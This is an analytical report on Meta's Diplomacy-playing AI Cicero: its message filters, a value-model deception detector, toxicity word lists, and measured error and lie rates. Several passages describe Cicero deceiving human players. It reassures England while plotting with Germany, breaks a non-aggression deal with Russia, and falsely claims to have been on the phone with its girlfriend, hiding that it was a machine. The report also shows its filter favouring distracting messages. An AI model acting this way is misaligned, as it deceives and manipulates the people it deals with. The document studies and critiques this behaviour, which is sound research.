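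The action model makes this kind of mistake. In one position from the supplement, it gave about a 94% probability that England would convoy an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium, although England had agreed to nothing, and the model put 85% on Belgium. In human games, such thanks usually follow a real agreement, so the model treated them as evidence of one.

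For this reason, the filter lets a message affect Cicero's score only by changing the predicted moves. piKL then lowers the probability of moves that would hurt the player making them. A message asking France to abandon Paris shouldn't score well merely because the action model predicts that people will do as they are told.

The protection is incomplete because the scoring still starts from the anchor policy, which piKL barely corrects when *λ* is high. The supplement's description of the filter's design as only partially solving the problem of cause and effect is therefore more accurate than its claim that planning "eliminates" the weakness in the Belgium example.

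The scoring also leaves out many of a message's effects. It covers only the current turn's moves, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. If a misleading message helps Cicero take Burgundy but makes France a permanent enemy, the filter counts the gain but not the anger the message itself caused. The filter also predicts a new response only from the recipient, so if Cicero tells Italy about the attack and Italy warns France, the score does not reflect the warning.

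### Dropping three messages out of eight

The filter compares eight candidate messages at a time. It acts only if the highest and lowest expected scores differ by at least 0.007, or if the highest is at least 1.1 times the lowest. It then drops the three with the lowest scores, and Cicero picks at random from the other five.

A difference of 0.007 is about 5% of the average score of 0.143. The factor of 1.1 matters only when Cicero is doing badly, because it is easier to meet than the 0.007 difference only if the lowest score is below 0.07, about half the average.

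This invented set of candidates continues the Burgundy example:

| Candidate message to France | Expected score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Italy looks ready to go for Marseilles." | 0.189 | Kept |
| "How are things going with England?" | 0.184 | Kept |
| "Good luck this turn!" | 0.184 | Kept |
| "Happy to keep talking this year." | 0.183 | Kept |
| "Do you think Russia is getting too big?" | 0.183 | Kept |
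| "Are you keeping an army in Burgundy?" | 0.179 | Dropped |
| "I may need Burgundy at some point." | 0.174 | Dropped |
| "I'm taking Burgundy this turn, sorry." | 0.165 | Dropped |

The highest and lowest scores differ by 0.024, which is enough to trigger the filter. The average expected score rises from 0.180 for all eight messages to 0.185 for the remaining five. Always sending the top message would have raised it to 0.189, about twice the gain. The team chose the more cautious rule to prevent the worst blunders without restricting the dialogue too much. Meta AI wrote in its announcement that Cicero filters messages to "maximize value", but this rule only removes the lowest-scoring messages.

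The filter drops three of the eight messages however many give the attack away, so it can be too strict or too lenient. If only one does, the filter also drops two harmless ones. If five do, two remain, and Cicero has a 40% chance of sending one of them. If all eight reveal the attack equally clearly, their scores will be close together and the filter will do nothing.

The filter alone also cannot stop Cicero from sending a message, because it always leaves at least five candidates. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, an outside analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Cicero may stay quiet when its filters reject every candidate, for example because none is strategically valuable. Under the published rule, that could happen only if other filters removed the candidates this one left.

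The team set the thresholds so that the filter would act about 15% of the time and wouldn't choose between messages based on tiny, probably meaningless differences. The paper gives no rejection rate from the live games. If the 15% held there, the filter rejected three-eighths of the candidates each time it acted, or about 5.6% of all candidates, roughly a tenth of the rate for the nonsense classifiers. In a game of 130 messages, it would have acted about 20 times and changed which message Cicero sent only about seven times, though announcing even one attack can lose a player a supply center.

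### How well it worked

To test the filter, Diplomacy experts looked at 127 situations where it would have acted and compared a message it had accepted with one it had rejected. When they preferred one of the two, they chose the accepted message 62% of the time (p < 0.05, so chance alone would produce a difference this large less than one time in twenty).

That is a modest result, because choosing at random would have given 50%. Even if the experts had a preference in all 127 cases, the split was about 79 to 48, and the true rate could plausibly be from 53% to 70%. The supplement doesn't give the number of ties, and the main paper omits the fact that the 62% excludes them. If a third of the pairs were ties, the accepted message was better in 41% of situations, worse in 25% and no different in the rest.

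A much simpler technique did better in a similar test. Before Cicero's first message of a game, the team inserted two expert-written sample messages into the conversation so that the dialogue model would imitate their style. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs, people preferred the messages produced this way 73% of the time.

The 62% also measures which messages experts liked, not how many leaks the filter caught. The team reports no labeled set of leaks from which to calculate recall. It also tried the filter on situations that expert players had picked out, but gives no figures for them. Its published simulations don't include a version of Cicero with only this filter removed. Brown said in his lecture that the method worked surprisingly well, but the published evidence supports only a small improvement in the cases where the filter acted.

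Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion who worked on Cicero, doubted that leaks did much harm. He told Vice, in *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, that as Cicero became more truthful, it was more likely to reveal an attack to the victim but still performed better. In his view, a player warned of an attack can't tell whether the warning is true, a trick or a double bluff, and a player who admits to attacking will be more believable when promising peace.

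Goff gave no figures, and players probably do act on some warnings. But if he is right, the value-based filter has a flaw that the expert comparison wouldn't reveal. Admitting to an attack hurts the sender's position immediately but may build trust that helps later, and the filter measures only the immediate harm. Some of the messages it removed as blunders may have helped Cicero in the long run.

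### What the filter favors

The scoring doesn't check whether a message is true. When Cicero is about to attack, "I'm taking Burgundy this turn" gets a low score because it is true and France might believe it. "I'll leave Burgundy alone" would probably get a high score because it is false and France might believe it. Cicero relied on its truthful intents and the intent-correspondence filter to prevent that lie.

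In the supplement, Brown and colleagues write that these two filters "explicitly choose utterances" for their effect on the other player. The intent-correspondence filter favors messages that strengthen the partner's belief that Cicero will do what it plans, and the value-based filter favors messages that lead the partner to act in ways that benefit Cicero. These aims are compatible when Cicero plans to help France into Belgium, because it gains if France believes the plan. The aims conflict when Cicero plans to attack France, because the more firmly France believes in the real plan, the better it will defend. The messages most likely to pass both filters are therefore ones that don't mention the attack.

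The team defends the filter by distinguishing discretion from lying. In the supplement, the team writes that good communication in Diplomacy "exercises discretion about the information revealed", and few players would expect a rival to announce an attack. The filter withholds some truths without replacing them with falsehoods, and whether that can be dishonest depends on how deception is defined. In Screenshot Media's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans*, Brown called deception a spectrum, said the team was filtering out its most extreme forms, and acknowledged that the bot would sometimes "strategically leave out information".

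This defense fits "Good luck this turn!" better than "Italy looks ready to go for Marseilles." The message about Italy may be true, but it got the highest score in the example because it might draw French armies away from Burgundy. Choosing a true statement because it might distract the other player goes further than keeping quiet. The published rule favors such messages only weakly, raising the chance of sending this one from one in eight to one in five. Always sending the highest-scoring message would have made Cicero much more manipulative without requiring it to say anything false.

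### Using the same value model to detect deception

Cicero's value model can also help judge messages from other players. *Should I Trust You?* describes a detector that uses it to find proposals that are too good to be true. The detector is meant to warn human players to think before accepting a suspicious offer.

The detector first translates a message into the moves it proposes for the sender and the recipient, then uses Cicero's value model to calculate three numbers. In the formulas below, *u*<sub>R</sub> and *u*<sub>S</sub> are the expected scores of the recipient and the sender. The proposed moves are *r*′ for the recipient and *s*′ for the sender. *r* is what the recipient would otherwise do, and *s* is what the sender might do instead of keeping the promise.

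- Bait, *u*<sub>R</sub>(*r*′, *s*′) − *u*<sub>R</sub>(*r*, *s*′), is what the recipient gains by going along if the sender keeps the promise.
- Switch, *u*<sub>R</sub>(*r*′, *s*′) − *u*<sub>R</sub>(*r*′, *s*), is what the recipient loses if the sender breaks it.
- Edge, *u*<sub>S</sub>(*r*′, *s*) − *u*<sub>S</sub>(*r*, *s*), is what the sender gains when the recipient goes along and the sender breaks the promise.

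In the paper's example, Austria tells Italy that Turkey is about to attack Serbia and asks for support in holding it. Italy would otherwise attack Vienna. If Austria holds, Italy gains 0.054 by helping. If Austria instead attacks Trieste, where Italy has an army, Italy is 0.102 worse off than if Austria had held. Austria gains 0.011 from Italy's help.

Edge closely resembles the quantity that Cicero's value-based filter rewards. Both depend on the sender's expected score when it carries out its real plan and the recipient responds to the message. A fair deal also benefits the sender, so a high edge doesn't prove deception. The detector therefore combines edge with the other two numbers and a numerical summary of the message's wording from BERT, a language model. A small neural network uses all of these to estimate the probability that the message is a lie.

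The researchers trained the network on about 1,800 messages from the twelve human games with labeled lies. They tested it on another 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies, and compared it with two ways of using Llama 3.1, a general-purpose language model from Meta. They also listed results from an earlier neural network and from the players who had received the messages:

| Who or what judged the messages | Precision | Recall |
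|---|---|---|
| Detector using Cicero's value model | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1, judging messages directly | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1, comparing promises with the orders Cicero predicted | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| Earlier neural network | 26.3% | 17.1% |
| Human recipients | 25.2% | 20.3% |

The detector flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. It caught slightly more lies than the human recipients did and made far fewer false accusations. But 20 messages are too few to establish that its precision is 95%. The comparison also leaves out a version of the same network without the three numbers from Cicero, so it doesn't show how much those numbers contributed.

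In a second test, on the webDiplomacy collection that Meta had used for training, the detector flagged 1.4% of messages. Human reviewers compared the senders' promises with their final orders and judged that 72.7% of the flagged messages were deceptive. Some of those senders may have meant what they wrote and changed their minds later, which the orders alone wouldn't show.

The detector missed 61 of the 80 lies in the first test. It had mistranslated 20 of them, and recall rose to 30% when people corrected the translations by hand. The other 41 contained no explicit moves that it could evaluate. Most of the bland messages that the value-based filter leaves for Cicero to send before an attack would also contain none. "Good luck this turn!", for example, proposes nothing, so the detector couldn't calculate a bait, a switch or an edge for it.

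## Offensive language, repetition and invented personal details

Cicero also filtered its messages with word lists and short rules, aimed mostly at faults that had little to do with the board or the plan. In a sample from the live games, they rejected about 15% of the dialogue model's raw messages, nearly always because a message was too short or repeated an earlier one.

### Why ordinary toxicity classifiers fail

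Developers often keep chatbots polite with a toxicity classifier, a model trained on comments that people have labeled abusive or harmless. Bakhtin and colleagues ruled this out because "Let's attack France" and "Why did you stab me?" are normal things to write in Diplomacy, where a stab is a betrayal. A classifier that flagged such messages as threats would have stopped Cicero from arranging attacks with its allies.

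The team reports no test of this, but there is evidence from chess. YouTube briefly banned the chess commentator Antonio Radić, who suspected that his talk of "black against white" was the cause. *Are Chess Discussions Racist?* (2020) drew on 681,995 comments from five popular chess channels and presents 1,000 that classifiers had flagged as hate speech but human readers judged harmless. These examples show that classifiers make this mistake, but not how often, because the collection includes only mistakes.

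Guragain, Estecha Garitagoitia and colleagues (2026), in *thaulab@EEUCA 2026*, measured this problem in chat from World of Tanks, an online game of tank battles. Their models had to tell "kill that Tiger", which refers to a tank, from "kill yourself", and sort messages into six categories from harmless to extremist. A general toxicity model called toxic-bert had a macro F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for the six categories, of 0.315. BERT, a language model with no earlier training on toxicity, scored 0.544. Toxic-bert put 75% of messages in the right category, but about 81% of the messages were harmless, so labeling everything harmless would have been more accurate. The comparison is a little unfair to toxic-bert, because the researchers kept its main network fixed and trained only a small one on top.

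Classifiers trained on a game's own chat do better but still make many mistakes. Pulipaka (2026), in *PSK@EEUCA 2026*, adapted Llama 3.1 to the same task and scored 0.623, placing fourth among 35 teams. The winner scored 0.704. Jia (2026), in *In-game Toxic Detection*, attributes the difficulty to very short messages full of slang and abbreviations. People also disagree about what counts as an insult. Guragain and colleagues found that 17% of the training examples were messages that had been labelled differently on different occasions.

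Meta could have trained a classifier on Diplomacy messages, but it would have needed many labeled messages. Only 60 of the 42,959 messages in the World of Tanks training set are threats. A word list was a reasonable choice for a fault that turned out to be rare in Cicero's games.

### Building the word list

The team started with *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, a public list that the image library Shutterstock had compiled to keep certain words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. In its notes to the list, Shutterstock calls the choice of words subjective and says it asked what it wouldn't want to suggest that people look at. That question makes sense for a picture search but has little to do with how players insult each other. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), which examined the use of such a list to clean web text, reports that the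 entries include "sex" and "porn". Blocking these words in Diplomacy does almost no harm, but it probably doesn't achieve much either.

The team then searched the human games for the most common hostile language and added words and text patterns to match it. Some of it was specific to Diplomacy or to online games, so a general classifier might have missed it. The team also blocked some language that was needlessly rude but not offensive.

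Finally, the team used the dialogue model to find more insults. They gave it an aggressive message followed by an opening such as "He's such a..." and let it complete the sentence, then added the common insults it produced to the list. This is a form of red teaming, in which developers attack their own system to find its weaknesses. It finds words that this particular model tends to use, but only those that the chosen prompts bring out. If most of the prompts began with "He's", for example, the team may have missed insults aimed mainly at women.

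### Repeated and very short messages

Language models often repeat themselves, and the human games made this worse because they contained many repeated messages. Cicero therefore rejected any candidate that exactly matched a message it had already sent that turn. This rule didn't catch messages with slightly different wording, such as "Can you support me into Greece?" and "Could you support me into Greece?", although a player would find them repetitive.

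Another rule dealt with short messages, because one dull reply made the next more likely to be dull. Cicero rejected a candidate of fewer than 20 characters in two situations:

- It would be Cicero's first message to that player in the turn.
- Cicero's previous message to that player in the turn also had fewer than 20 characters.

In a test-game conversation that Bakhtin and colleagues published, Cicero, playing France, wrote to Turkey, "I'll work with you but I need Tunis for now." When Turkey refused, Cicero answered, "No, I need it." The rule allowed this 14-character reply because it followed a longer message. Cicero's next message had to be longer, and it was: "You have Serbia and Rome to take."

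The cut-off is arbitrary. "Good luck this turn!" could open a conversation only because the exclamation mark brings it to 20 characters. The rule also blocked some useful answers. If Italy began a turn by asking for support into Greece, Cicero couldn't just reply "Sure". It had to write something longer, which gave the dialogue model more chances to make a mistake.

### Claims about a life outside the game

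Diplomacy players chat about their jobs, their time zones, earlier games and problems with the website. The dialogue model learned to do the same, but it had no information about these things, and Cicero had no life outside the game. A message like "sorry, my internet dropped", which is usually true when a person writes it, would be made up if Cicero wrote it.

The other filters were poorly suited to catching invented personal details, such as an excuse about a bad internet connection. People often complain about their internet, so the nonsense classifiers were unlikely to flag such an excuse, and it would seldom trigger the intent-correspondence filter.

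The team therefore had people mark invented claims in games that Cicero's models played among themselves, and used the marked messages to compile about 100 words and phrases to block. The supplement gives "timezone", "previous game" and "internet" as examples. A list like this can miss topics that nobody has thought of. For instance, "I have to pick up my kids" contains none of those three terms. Cicero did once tell a player that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

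The list also blocked harmless remarks along with false claims. If a player asked whether Cicero's internet was working, the filter would have blocked both "I don't know anything about the internet" and an invented story about a broken router. Blocking the whole topic made sense because Cicero had little true to say about it and didn't need to discuss it to play well.

### Names, links and copied notices

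Other rules rejected messages containing web addresses, email addresses or common first names, mainly to protect privacy, because language models sometimes reproduce parts of their training text. The website had already removed personal information automatically before giving Meta the games. Bakhtin and colleagues checked this process against 100 games redacted by hand and found that it had missed nothing. The site also applied it to the conversations that Cicero saw during live games. The team prevented the dialogue model from producing the markers that stood for removed text, and the filters rejected messages that imitated them.

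The same group of rules rejected imitations of the website's automated messages. The site inserts these messages into players' conversations, so the model had learned to write them. An imitation could do more harm than an ordinary mistake, because a player might take it for an announcement from the site. The remaining rules in the group caught damaged text and odd formatting carried over from the training data.

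### How often the filters acted

To measure these filters, the team took a random sample of 1,330 raw messages that the dialogue model had written in situations from the first 15 live games. Bakhtin and colleagues give these results:

| Reason for rejection | Messages | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | 133 | 10.0% |
| Repeated | 51 | 3.8% |
| Formatting, names, links and similar | 14 | 1.1% |
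| Claims about matters outside the game | 10 | 0.8% |
| Offensive or rude language | 4 | 0.3% |
| Passed all of these filters | 1,124 | 84.5% |

The rows add up to 1,336 because a few messages broke more than one rule. Short and repeated messages account for 184 of the 212 violations, or 87%, so these filters mostly blocked dull messages. The 84.5% of messages that passed these rules also had to pass the other filters.

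The table counts four offensive or rude messages, but the supplement's text says the filters triggered three times in a sample of about 1,300, or 0.2%. The team doesn't explain the difference, but it hardly matters because, with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 0.1% to about 0.8%.

Applying the sample's published rates to 5,277 unfiltered messages gives an estimate of 12 to 16 with blocked language, or roughly one every three games. This suggests that the word list rarely blocked messages in ordinary play, though even one slur every three games would have been a serious problem.

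All these percentages are flag rates. Nobody read the 1,330 messages to find offensive ones that the list had missed, so the share it caught is unknown. The 0.3% could include harmless messages that contained a listed word, and it excludes insults that used no listed words. The 0.8% for invented personal details has the same limitations. Bakhtin and colleagues write that their filters for toxic language prevented "most, but not all" bad behavior in games with people, but they don't report how much got through.

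### Cicero under provocation

A low average rate of offensive messages doesn't show how the model behaved when someone insulted it. If one in 50 of its messages answered an insult, and one in ten of those answers was offensive, offensive replies would make up only 0.2% of all messages, about the rate in the sample.

The rate is probably higher in hostile conversations, because the dialogue model imitated the recent conversation and its training data included many hateful and aggressive messages. Bakhtin and colleagues found that the model was unlikely to produce offensive language in a peaceful conversation but could easily be prompted to do so. They deliberately prompted it this way to collect insults for the word list, but don't report how often this worked or how many of the offensive replies the finished list would have stopped.

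The live games did not replace that test. Some of the arguments in them were heated, but the players were trying to win and didn't know they were talking to a machine. People who do know often try to make it say something outrageous. To find out how Cicero would have responded to such attempts, the team would have needed to test it in hostile conversations and have people read the messages that passed the filters.

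Generating another candidate also helps less in a hostile conversation. The next candidate will almost certainly be polite if the conversation has been calm, but after an exchange of insults it may be just as hostile as the one before, and it will pass the filter if it contains none of the listed words.

### What a word list misses and what it blocks

Many rude messages contain no offensive words. Most word lists would pass "You were never any good at this game, and everyone is laughing at you" or a sarcastic "great move, as always". The nonsense classifiers might accept both too, because people do write such things. The value-based filter might reject them if it predicted that the recipient would retaliate that turn, but it measured the harm to Cicero's score, not to the other player.

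Word lists also block harmless messages. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) collects sentences that contain commonly blocked words, including one about "using violence and intimidation to force a political ultimatum". A Diplomacy player might write something similar about Russia. *Negative words can be harmful*, a blog post that promotes a newer list, criticizes the one Cicero used as outdated because it treats words such as "queer" as toxic. The post acknowledges that any word list has trouble identifying toxicity, which depends on context, but notes that lists are convenient and easy to apply to large amounts of text.

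Letting harmful messages through was a bigger concern than blocking harmless ones. Even if all four rejections in the sample were mistakes, Cicero would have lost only 0.3% of its candidate messages.

### Masculine pronouns

Bakhtin and colleagues noticed that Cicero also overused "he", "him" and "his", a habit that the dialogue model had picked up from human players and that the filters did nothing about. In one conversation they published as a success, Cicero tells Italy that "he went to Armenia", meaning the player running Turkey. Players in the league couldn't see one another's usernames, so Cicero would have had no basis there for assuming an opponent was a man.

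The team searched the training data for nine common pronouns. Masculine forms made up 75% of the occurrences, feminine forms 1%, and "they", "them" and "their" the other 24%. The imbalance in references to individual players was probably greater, because "they" can also refer to two countries or a group of armies. The team gives no comparable figures for Cicero's own messages, so it isn't clear whether the model reproduced the bias or made it stronger.

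The nonsense classifiers could hardly have corrected Cicero's habit of calling other players "he", since human players wrote the same way. A rule against masculine pronouns would have been easy to add but would have discarded many useful messages over a single word. Replacing "he" with "they" in the training data might have worked better. The team warned that the habit could misgender players and reinforce stereotypes about who plays board games, and advised future researchers to watch for the problem.

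## What reached the other players

The filters discarded more than half of Cicero's candidate messages in the live games, but faulty and misleading messages still got through. Nobody has published an error rate for the messages Cicero sent. The evidence consists of examples researchers picked out and one later study that counted broken promises and suspected lies.

### How many candidates survived

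Bakhtin and colleagues report live rejection rates of 52.78% for the nonsense classifiers, 18.78% for the intent-correspondence filter, and 15.5% for the word lists and short rules together. They don't report how often these filters rejected the same message. If each rate is a share of all raw candidates, between 13% and 47% of candidates passed all of them (calculated from the published rates):

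| Assumption about overlap | Candidates that survived | Candidates needed for 5,277 messages |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate failed more than one group of filters | 12.9% | 40,800 |
| The groups rejected candidates independently | 32.4% | 16,300 |
| The nonsense classifiers rejected everything the others did | 47.2% | 11,200 |

Both extremes are unlikely. Twelve of the nonsense classifiers received the intent, so they probably rejected many of the same candidates as the intent-correspondence filter. But the rules against short messages mostly removed the kind of candidate that the classifiers tended to accept. A survival rate of 30% to 40% would fit both patterns, but nothing published establishes the actual rate.

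The last column is a minimum. The value-based filter compared eight candidate messages at a time, and Cicero sent only one of them. If it did this for every message it sent, the dialogue model wrote at least 42,000 candidates over the 40 games, and many of the unsent ones had nothing wrong with them.

### Errors that got through

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero occasionally sent messages that didn't fit the board or the conversation (grounding errors), contradicted its plans, or were strategically weak. They suspect that players didn't take these as signs of a machine because they had only five minutes per turn and because people make similar mistakes. They expected games with longer negotiations to be harder for Cicero.

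"Occasionally" may understate how often nonsense reached the other players. If 5% to 9% of the messages that passed the nonsense classifiers were still nonsense, as the labeled sets suggest, a game of 130 messages would have contained between seven and eleven nonsense messages, minus any that the other filters removed.

Messages that contradicted Cicero's plan were probably rarer. Experts found 20 among 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of the agent played against people. The intent-correspondence filter, which compares how likely Cicero's planned move looks before and after a message, caught 13 of those 20 and rejected 24% of the other messages. About 0.9% of the messages it accepted would therefore have contradicted the plan, or roughly one per game. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only seven missed messages, and the final version may have made fewer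 such mistakes.

Bakhtin and colleagues published one failure in full, from a test game between Cicero, playing Austria, and one of the researchers, playing Italy. Cicero asked whether Italy could move its army in Venice to Piedmont and its army in Apulia to Venice. Italy said it was already planning to. Later, Cicero wrote, "I'm not a fan of the move to Venice", and asked whether Italy was going to hold there. Italy protested that the move had been Cicero's idea. Italy agreed to hold in Venice, and Cicero replied that they were "all good", without acknowledging the contradiction.

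None of the filters seems well suited to catching this contradiction. The objection to a move into Venice was sensible by itself and fit the board. To catch the problem, a nonsense classifier would have had to compare the message with Cicero's earlier request, and none of the fake messages used in training was designed to teach that. The intent-correspondence filter checks messages only against Cicero's planned orders, while this message was about Italy's. Conditioning on the intent may even have caused the mistake. Cicero chose new orders for Italy each time it planned, so both messages could have matched the intents behind them and still contradicted each other.

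Talking helped Cicero coordinate with other players, but people still coordinated better. For the league games, Meta's team compared Cicero's final orders with those it would have given before anyone had spoken that turn. The team counted how often one player supported another's move and the other player made that move. This happened 2.6 times per game with Cicero's final orders and 2.1 times with the orders from before the talks. For the human players in the same games, the figure was 3.5.

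### Three cases of alleged deception

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey of deceptive behavior by AI systems, describes the best-known examples of Cicero misleading people. Park and colleagues were responding to the Cicero team's description of it as "largely honest and helpful", and to a statement by Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's lead authors, that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. After examining game transcripts, they concluded that Cicero was "an expert liar". They reported numerous deceptions but gave no count.

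Anyone can check some of this, because Meta released data and visualizations of the games along with Cicero's code. According to the documentation, *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus*, the release includes only conversations with players who agreed to it. The logs are therefore an incomplete record of the 5,277 messages. A reader can generally recognize a double-cross only if both the accomplice and the victim consented, because doing so requires seeing Cicero's conversations with each of them.

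#### France, Germany and England

In game 438141, Cicero played France. According to Park and colleagues, Cicero first decided with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded it. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.

The intent-correspondence filter was the one most likely to catch the promise to England. If Cicero's orders for that turn helped the German attack, a promise to defend England should have made those orders look less likely. There are several reasons why the message might have passed anyway:

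- The promise was conditional and may not have named a unit or a move, so it may have barely changed the predicted orders.
- The filter tested only the current turn's orders. If the attack was due a turn later, the promise didn't contradict anything the filter checked.
- The filter rejected a message only if the probability of the planned orders fell by more than 0.005. If that is a plain difference in probability, as the team's description suggests, orders that started below 0.5% could never fall far enough. A surprise attack on a friendly neighbor may well start that low.
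- Cicero may not have been planning to attack when it wrote the promise.

The other filters would have been little help, because the nonsense classifiers had learned to accept convincing human lies and the value-based filter would probably have favored a promise that made England easier to invade.

The last reason in the list is the hardest to check. Cicero replanned with every message, so the conversation and the final orders don't reveal its plan at any moment in between. In the fast league games, Cicero didn't have a single plan. To save time, Meta used a separate machine for the conversation with each opponent and another to update the orders. The machine writing to England did not stop to process a new message from Germany. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that this made messages slightly out of date with respect to other conversations. A promise to England and a plot with Germany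 could therefore each have faithfully reported a different plan.

Park and colleagues reject the idea that Cicero simply changed its mind, because it reassured England only after making the plan with Germany. That is a good argument against one change of mind, but it doesn't rule out two. A delay between machines could also produce contradictory messages a few seconds apart. But neither explanation fits the whole sequence very well, in which Cicero plotted with Germany, reassured England and then told Germany that they were ready.

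Another possible explanation is that Cicero double-crossed England by imitating how people talk in that situation, rather than by accident or by design. Its planner chose orders only for the current turn and relied on a model of human play to forecast the next one, so the planner could not have worked out that it should first lull England and then attack. But the dialogue model received Cicero's conversations with all six opponents, so its input included the plot with Germany when it wrote to England. It had also learned from thousands of games in which people conspired with one neighbor and reassured another.

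Meta used a "truthful" subset of the data to train the model that labeled intents, but the dialogue model still learned from lies. Park and colleagues write that Meta trained Cicero on the truthful subset, which wrongly suggests that the dialogue model saw few lies.

Whichever explanation is right, England received a false assurance about the North Sea. Park and colleagues add that repeated deception helped Cicero win this game, in which it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. The size of the win doesn't establish that deception helped, because Cicero was a very strong tactical player and nobody can say how the game would have gone if it had told England nothing.

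In the same game, Cicero committed what Park and colleagues call a betrayal. It agreed with England to keep a zone free of units, then quickly proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. The agreement may have matched Cicero's plan at the time. The later proposal probably matched its new plan, so the intent-correspondence filter would not have rejected it. None of the filters checked messages to one player against promises made to another.

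#### The agreement with Russia

In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite having a non-aggression agreement with Russia's human player. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had thought Russia "would take the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and turn on Austria. Park and colleagues took this case from a 2022 account by Belfield and don't mention how long after the agreement the attack came.

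A filter could have prevented this only by rejecting the original promise not to attack Russia. If Cicero had no plan to attack Russia that turn, the promise would have correctly passed the intent-correspondence filter. But an agreement not to attack also covers future turns, which the filter didn't test. Cicero later broke the agreement through its orders, which the message filters never examined.

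The planner slightly favored orders that kept Cicero's promises. When choosing its own orders, Cicero added together their expected score and 0.003 times the logarithm of their probability given the conversation. If a promise made one set of orders look ten times less likely than another, Cicero would still choose it if its expected score was more than about 0.007 higher, or 0.7% of the game's points. A promise could decide between two nearly equal options but wouldn't stop Cicero from making a profitable attack.

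Cicero's explanation to Russia is a separate problem. It could have been true, because the planner predicted other players' moves, and a likely Russian attack would have been a good reason to strike first. But the dialogue model received only the planned moves, not the reasons for them, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited control over how Cicero explained its actions. The model wrote the sort of thing a person might say after a stab, so any accuracy was largely luck. The classifier trained on false justifications would probably have accepted the explanation, because it was an ordinary reason for an Austrian player to give.

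To find out whether the promise was false from the start, a researcher would need the orders Cicero was planning when it made the promise. To test the explanation, they would also need the planner's forecast of Russia's moves just before the attack. The exchange that Park and colleagues quote contains neither.

#### The phone call

Cicero's equipment once failed for ten minutes during a game. When Cicero came back, a player asked where it had been, and it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, another of Cicero's lead authors, made the exchange public in 2022.

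The statement was false whatever orders Cicero planned, which makes it the clearest falsehood of the three. It is also the weakest evidence of a strategy, because the dialogue model had no information about the equipment failure and so had no true explanation to hide. People who go quiet during a game have often been on the phone, and the model gave a typical answer.

The list of blocked words was the only filter aimed at this fault. It included "internet", so it would have stopped Cicero from blaming its internet connection, which would have been false but closer to the truth than the phone call. The phone call excuse evidently either got past the list or went out before the team had added the relevant words.

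Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have helped Cicero by making the player trust it as a person with a girlfriend, but there is no evidence of how the player reacted. The harm to the player is clearer. They asked a sincere question, and the answer hid both the failure and the fact that they were talking to a machine.

#### Meta's response

The cases attracted wide attention in May 2024, when the journal *Patterns* published the final version of the survey *AI deception*. Park called Cicero a "master of deception" in the NY Post's *Meta’s AI system ‘Cicero’ learning how to lie, deceive humans*. Meta replied to the newspaper that "the models our researchers built are trained solely to play the game Diplomacy," a statement the blog Prophecy Update (2024) reproduces from a Futurism article.

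The reply doesn't dispute any of the examples. It fairly answers the worry that Cicero might start deceiving people elsewhere, since Cicero was built only to play Diplomacy. But it doesn't address whether Cicero had been honest with the people it played, even though Meta's own project page had presented Cicero's "use of honesty" as one of its strengths.

A later forum post, *We need to talk about Cicero*, objects that Meta's research article flagged none of these deceptions, although they were "flagrant and many". The article does say that some messages contradicted Cicero's plans, but it doesn't describe the cases above, and its only detailed example of a failure is the harmless confusion over Venice. The post is less accurate in crediting outsiders with the whole discovery, because a member of Meta's team told the story about the phone call.

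### Games against people who knew

Wongkamjan and colleagues provide the only measured rates. In their 24 games against forewarned players, people filled 69 places and copies of Cicero filled the other 99. Each game had two to four human players, some of whom played more than once, and they received at least $70. A game usually lasted 14 movement turns. Players had ten minutes to negotiate in each turn, twice as long as in Meta's league games.

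People labeled every message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and marked whether they believed each message they received. The researchers could not collect such labels from Cicero, so the study has no direct count of its lies. They instead built a detector for broken commitments, which translates a message into the moves the sender promises to make, then checks whether those moves appear in the sender's final orders.

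The following table combines the results. The percentages of labeled lies are calculated separately for each kind of recipient:

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Lies, according to the sender | Suspected lies | Broken commitments found by the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 45 (2.0%) | 162 (7.1%) | 35 (1.5%) |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 273 (5.3%) | not applicable | 63 (1.2%) |
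| Cicero to person | 6,960 | unknown | 1,005 (14.4%) | 53 (0.8%) |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | unknown | not applicable | 77 (0.6%) |

Per message, people lied to Cicero roughly two and a half times as often as they lied to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report rates of 3.7% and 0.6%, about a sixfold difference, but they divided both counts by all the messages that people sent, and people wrote to Cicero more often than to each other. The researchers suggest that players lied to Cicero more because they expected it not to hold a grudge.

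#### Suspected lies

Players suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected other people, but this is poor evidence that it lied. In messages between people, which the senders had labeled as truthful or not, players made 162 accusations and caught only five of the 45 lies. There is no reason to think they judged Cicero much better, and they may have distrusted it because they knew it was a machine or because its messages were odd.

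The senders' labels also have problems. Senders labeled 75 of 1,611 messages from people as lies, while experts who reviewed the same messages judged 16 to be lies. Both groups identified only three of the same messages as lies. Some senders had marked a promise as true and then broken it, and others had lied about a relationship in a way that experts couldn't recognize from the messages.

Many surveyed players did not find Cicero trustworthy or pleasant to talk to, even after its messages had been filtered. In a survey with 42 responses, 45% agreed that human players had communicated transparently, and 17% agreed that the AI players had. Just over half disagreed that they enjoyed talking with the AIs.

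#### Broken commitments

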